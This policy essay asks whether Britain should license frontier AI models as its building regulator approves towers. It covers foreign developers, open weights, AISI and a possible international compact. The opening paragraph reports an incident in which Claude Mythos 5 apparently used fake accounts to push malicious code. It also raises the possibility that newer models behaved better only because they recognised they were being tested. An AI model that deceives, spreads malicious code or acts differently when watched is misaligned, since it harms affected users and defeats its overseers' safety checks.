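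Even expert and honest reviewers can disagree on a question that could decide whether a safety case succeeds. Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations of the July incident on the same day, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could have come from better training, or the newer models might have detected that they were being tested.

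The most promising arrangement is probably for a public regulator to make the decision and appoint the auditors itself, with developers paying through fees. The BSR already works this way when it sends batches of applications to engineering firms. The regulator could assign one team of auditors to attack the case, which would help counter the bias that worries Leveson. It would also need a rule for disagreements. If nobody can resolve a dispute about whether a model is safe or has merely recognised the test, that should count against approval, because the author of a safety case has to overcome the assumption that the system is unsafe.

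## What a British approval could stop

The BSR can stop work on a tower in Leeds because the construction takes place in England, even if the developer is foreign and the cladding is imported. But a company can train a frontier model in Texas, run it from a data centre in Ireland and sell it to a bank in Leeds without owning anything in Britain. Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes them as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. That is largely true of training, but Britain has more influence over sales.

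### Three powers and three developers

An AI regulator could have the power to stop a training run, stop the supply of a model in the UK, or recall a model already in use. No British body has any of these powers over frontier models as such. The table's entries are inferences about what a new Act of Parliament could achieve in practice.

| Power | American developer that sells access over the internet | Chinese developer that publishes its weights | Developer that trains a model in Britain |
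|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | No, except by threatening to refuse later sales | No | Yes, but the developer could move the run abroad |
| Stop supply in the UK | Mostly | Only to users and hosts that obey the law | Yes |
| Recall the model | For British users | No | Yes, unless someone has published or stolen the weights |

Parliament could make it a crime to train a model in Texas without British approval, but British inspectors could not enter the data centre. The regulator's only power would be to block later sales in Britain if the developer had not taken agreed precautions during training. That would give the developer a reason to be careful, but it would not stop a dangerous run. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI told Parliament that the summer's incidents with AI agents had all arisen in testing or development, so a power to block British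 sales would have come too late to prevent any of them. Of these incidents, British law could most easily have applied to the one in a test that AISI itself ran.

Inspectors could enter a British data centre and shut down a training run there. However, the developer could copy its code and data to rented machines in another country, an option that a builder does not have with a building site. A law could cover whoever controls the training from Britain, wherever the machines are. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its managers there could be held responsible for a run that they directed abroad. Its American parent company might then move the decision to California.

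Stopping companies from supplying a model in Britain is easier, and Parliament has already given the communications regulator, Ofcom, similar powers. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can fine foreign companies and ask a court to order internet providers to block their services. Some people would get around a block on an AI model by disguising their location, but banks and hospitals would not.

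The law could also place duties on the businesses that use or host a model. When people move into a new tower too early, the accountable person commits the offence, even if somebody else built it. Parliament could similarly forbid British businesses from using an unapproved model and British cloud companies from hosting one. This is probably the only way to restrict a Chinese open-weight model, because its developer may have no office, customers or revenue in Britain.

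### Why nobody can recall published weights

If a type of cladding turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer can stop selling it, inspectors can find the buildings that have it, and the owners can take it down. This is slow and expensive, but each panel is in one place and can't be copied like a file. Copies of a model's published weights, however, may be running on computers no regulator knows about, and the developer cannot switch them off.

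The decision to publish is therefore the last chance to stop an open-weight model, and for a Chinese model, someone in China makes that decision. A British ban on business use would still help if the model gave bad medical advice, because most of the harm would come through clinics and companies that obey the law, but it would do little to stop terrorists from using a model to make a weapon.

Open-weight models also reduce what a regulator gains by refusing closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In summer 2026 the BSR took a median of 22 weeks to approve new towers. If an AI regulator took that long to refuse a closed model, an open model with similar cyber skills might appear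 around the time of the decision.

Refusing open models also has drawbacks. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) judged that open release had so far benefited research and innovation, and argued that any restriction would need a high standard of evidence. Open models have become much more capable since, which strengthens the case for restrictions. But the Commons committee expects their low price to speed up adoption, so a ban would disrupt more companies the longer Britain waits.

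### Harm that starts abroad

A fire in the Leeds tower would endanger people in and around it, and the BSR can protect most of them by keeping the building empty until it is safe. An AI model, however, can harm people even in countries where nobody is allowed to use it. Narayan told Parliament that every organisation affected by the summer's incidents had met its own jurisdiction's cyber security standards.

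Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suffered a serious attack in late November 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted it (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The investigation was still under way, and nobody had publicly identified a model. If the attackers worked abroad, a ban on supplying their model in Britain would not have stopped them.

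A British ban could prevent some kinds of harm much more effectively than others. Suppose that 3% of a model's users are in Britain, and that every user in the world is equally likely to use it to attack a British target. Cutting off the British users would prevent only 3% of those attacks. But if the harm comes from the model starting sexual conversations with children, a ban would prevent most of the harm to British children, because they use the model in Britain.

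A British power over supply would work best against smaller, local harms and worst against catastrophes such as biological attacks. AI safety cases are mainly meant to rule out such catastrophes, which weakens the comparison with buildings.

### British law and policy so far

Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By that September, according to the Tony Blair Institute, the government was drafting a bill. Media reports suggested the bill would make developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. More than two years later, Britain has no frontier AI law, and AISI is still a directorate of a government department.

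AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, but it has gained a lot of access through cooperation. In a debate in May 2026 published by Westminster Brief, the government said that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this access has been under threat. The Commons committee notes that even if the access continues, a company can keep an incident to itself or ignore AISI when they disagree about whether a model is safe.

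Critics in Parliament have grown impatient. In a June Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament, one speaker complained that "wait and see" had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action". In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers could too easily pass liability to the less powerful companies that deploy their systems. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever was best able to prevent harm, which is close to the principle behind duty holders. The government's reply was due on 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

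Ministers began to sound firmer in the autumn. Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also urged developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but no law requires them to do so.

The measures announced the same day were narrower. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) commits the government to considering how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and how to protect essential services from AI agents that evade human oversight. The government planned to do this partly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for services such as hospitals and water companies and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers. The bill would require these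 organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Such reports would be useful, but nothing the government has announced would let an official refuse approval for a model.

### The ten gaps

The Commons committee opened its inquiry in October with evidence from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and recommends how to address each. The right-hand column below is an inference about how far a British law could fill each gap when the developer is abroad.

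| What the committee found missing | Reach over a developer abroad |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Good, for any model supplied in Britain |
| Legal powers to obtain access to models | Only as a condition of British sales |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Only as a condition of British sales |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | Very little |
| Evidence of safety before release | Good for closed models, poor for open weights |
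| Compulsory incident reports | Partial, because incidents inside a foreign company are hard to discover |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Good for closed models, but only in Britain |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Very little |
| Liability and redress | Depends on whether the company has assets in Britain |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Mainly staff who work in Britain |

The committee thinks no single kind of law will be enough, and suggests combining targeted regulation with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the closest of these to the Building Safety Act, because it would make the developer responsible before anyone had been hurt. The government is expected to answer a select committee within two months, so its reply is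 due in January 2027.

On 29 November, AISI's directors added to the pressure by briefing Burnham on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times reports that they warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and said there is no reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems.

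Burnham published the letter the next day and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also sets out plans for an international agreement and repeats the commitment to pass the cyber bill, but it does not announce a frontier AI bill.

### The case for acting alone

Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, wants the government to keep its manifesto promise without waiting for other countries. Ritchie proposes starting with commitments that companies have already made. In Seoul in 2024, 16 major companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay within them. Under this proposal, a British regulator would enforce similar commitments and require testing before deployment.

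Part of Ritchie's argument is about efficiency. If the government wants models to resist jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), it can ask a few developers once instead of asking thousands of their customers, who lack the expertise and access to fix the problem. Car safety works similarly, with rules for drivers and separate rules requiring manufacturers to fit seatbelts.

Ritchie argues that a regulator would strengthen the government's position in negotiations with companies and other countries by giving it a choice about whether to allow a model. The regulator would not have to block models that Britain wants. Britain would also learn which rules work, and could use that experience in international talks.

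The efficiency argument is the stronger of the two. Britain's bargaining power depends on what a developer would lose by leaving, and its market has about 70 million people, compared with about 450 million in the EU. OpenAI's framework for meeting Californian and EU rules suggests that large developers will accept moderate duties to keep a big market. Britain could probably demand tests that developers already run for other jurisdictions, but it would have less leverage to make them redesign a model or wait many months for a decision.

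### The risk of losing access

The main argument against Britain acting alone is that it would lose a model's benefits but remain exposed to its dangers. If an American model helped someone start a pandemic, the virus would still reach Britain, and British scientists might not have the model that could help them find a cure.

Ritchie thinks this argument works best where defence is easier than attack. With biological weapons, attack is easier, because an attacker can try again if a virus fails, while a failed vaccine leaves people unprotected. Wide access could then increase the danger by equipping attackers inside Britain too. Ritchie adds that the argument does not apply to local harms, such as a chatbot that talks to children about sex.

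That answer works well for biology and local harms, but less well for cyber-attacks. The Cabinet Office says two government pilots with frontier AI have helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in public computer systems. A refusal that covered government defenders would leave such weaknesses open while foreign attackers used the same model. The regulator could avoid this by approving a model for vetted defenders before deciding on wider release, as OpenAI does with some of its models' strongest cyber abilities.

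Companies might also move research out of Britain or launch their models here last. A supply rule would give them little reason to move, because it would apply to a model wherever they had trained it, but a rule about training would give them more. Late launches are more likely. If British approval were as slow as the BSR's, customers here would usually be a version or two behind everyone else. That would be inconvenient for users of an ordinary chatbot but could be dangerous in cyber defence.

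### Whether companies would still cooperate with AISI

The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that AISI should never become a regulator, because companies would stop trusting it. Companies might withhold a model or a worrying test result if AISI could use it to block a release. To address this concern, Ritchie proposes two separate bodies with strict limits on what they share. AISI already keeps companies' confidential information from existing regulators such as Ofcom.

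Keeping AISI separate from the regulator has drawbacks that Ritchie does not discuss. The regulator might approve a model that AISI knew was dangerous. It would also need its own experts, in a field with very few. Parliament could get around the first problem by requiring developers to include any AISI findings in their applications. AISI would then not have to report developers to the regulator, though companies might become less willing to give it access to their models.

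Ritchie's other reply is that voluntary cooperation may decline anyway. AISI currently gives companies a useful free service, but as models become more dangerous, a company may prefer not to hear about a new risk, because knowing about it could expose it to a negligence claim. If that happened, Britain would have neither a regulator nor reliable access, so it would be safer to create the legal power while companies are still cooperating.

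### When Washington cut off access

According to Ritchie, the US government unilaterally blocked people outside America from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release, and the British government had no say and no recourse. Ritchie sees this as a failure of British sovereignty, as was Anthropic's earlier decision about who should get early access to Mythos. British ministers had no formal influence over that decision either, although AISI had tested the model.

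The episode weakens the argument that Britain can secure access by regulating lightly, because British users lost the model even though Britain had no frontier AI law. It also suggests that a government with authority over the developer can quickly cut off foreign users' access to a closed model.

The Fable case is weaker support for a British regulator. A power to refuse models would not have let Britain keep Fable, just as the BSR can stop a developer from building flats but cannot make one build them. For that, Britain would need contracts, alternative suppliers or something the Americans wanted in return. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness who had negotiated to bring 100,000 AI chips to Britain argued that a country builds leverage first by securing enough of the inputs it cannot make itself. Those chips come from Nvidia, an American company, so even securing them leaves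 Britain partly dependent on American decisions.

### Recognising other countries' approvals

Mutual recognition would let a developer get approval in one country and use it in others. This would reduce the disadvantage to Britain of regulating alone, because a company would not have to repeat the process for a fairly small market. Britain already relies on the decisions of some trusted foreign regulators when it licenses medicines.

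For now there are few AI approvals to recognise, because neither California nor the EU requires a regulator's consent before release. Governments could begin by accepting each other's tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI. AISI and these bodies could agree on how to test for a particular danger and share the work.

Recognition could also bring back the problem of builders choosing their own inspectors. If approval in any member country were enough, developers would have a reason to apply to the most lenient regulator, and governments might compete to attract them. Britain should therefore keep the power to stop supply at home even after recognising a foreign approval. In aviation, for example, British authorities had relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, but they banned the aircraft from British airspace on 12 March 2019,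 a day before the American regulator grounded it.

### What an international agreement would need

Recognition would not help with a model that its home country never checked. For such models, Britain needs the cooperation of governments in the countries where developers train them. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The committee has asked for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention the same year.

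Burnham's proposed compact has four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The outline does not commit any government to refusing a dangerous model, so the compact could meet its aims without creating a mandatory stop anywhere.

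An agreement that closed the gap would have to commit each country with a frontier developer to a law requiring approval before large training runs and before release. It would also have to give the other countries some way to check that each was enforcing its law. The Cabinet Office hopes that British firms can lead in AI verification, but checking a company's claims is easier when its own government wants them checked.

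Such an agreement would be useful for closed models even if only some countries joined at first. If only the United States joined Britain, American regulators could still stop dangerous runs that British officials cannot. For open-weight models, the agreement would need much wider participation. If nine countries refused to let their developers publish a dangerous model and a tenth allowed it, people in all ten could download it. The nine refusals would only delay this until the developer in the tenth country caught up.

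If open models remain four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, a new closed model gives some warning of what attackers will soon be able to download. The British government could use those months, without anyone's agreement, to give hospitals, water companies and banks supervised access to the closed model so that they can find and fix their weaknesses first.
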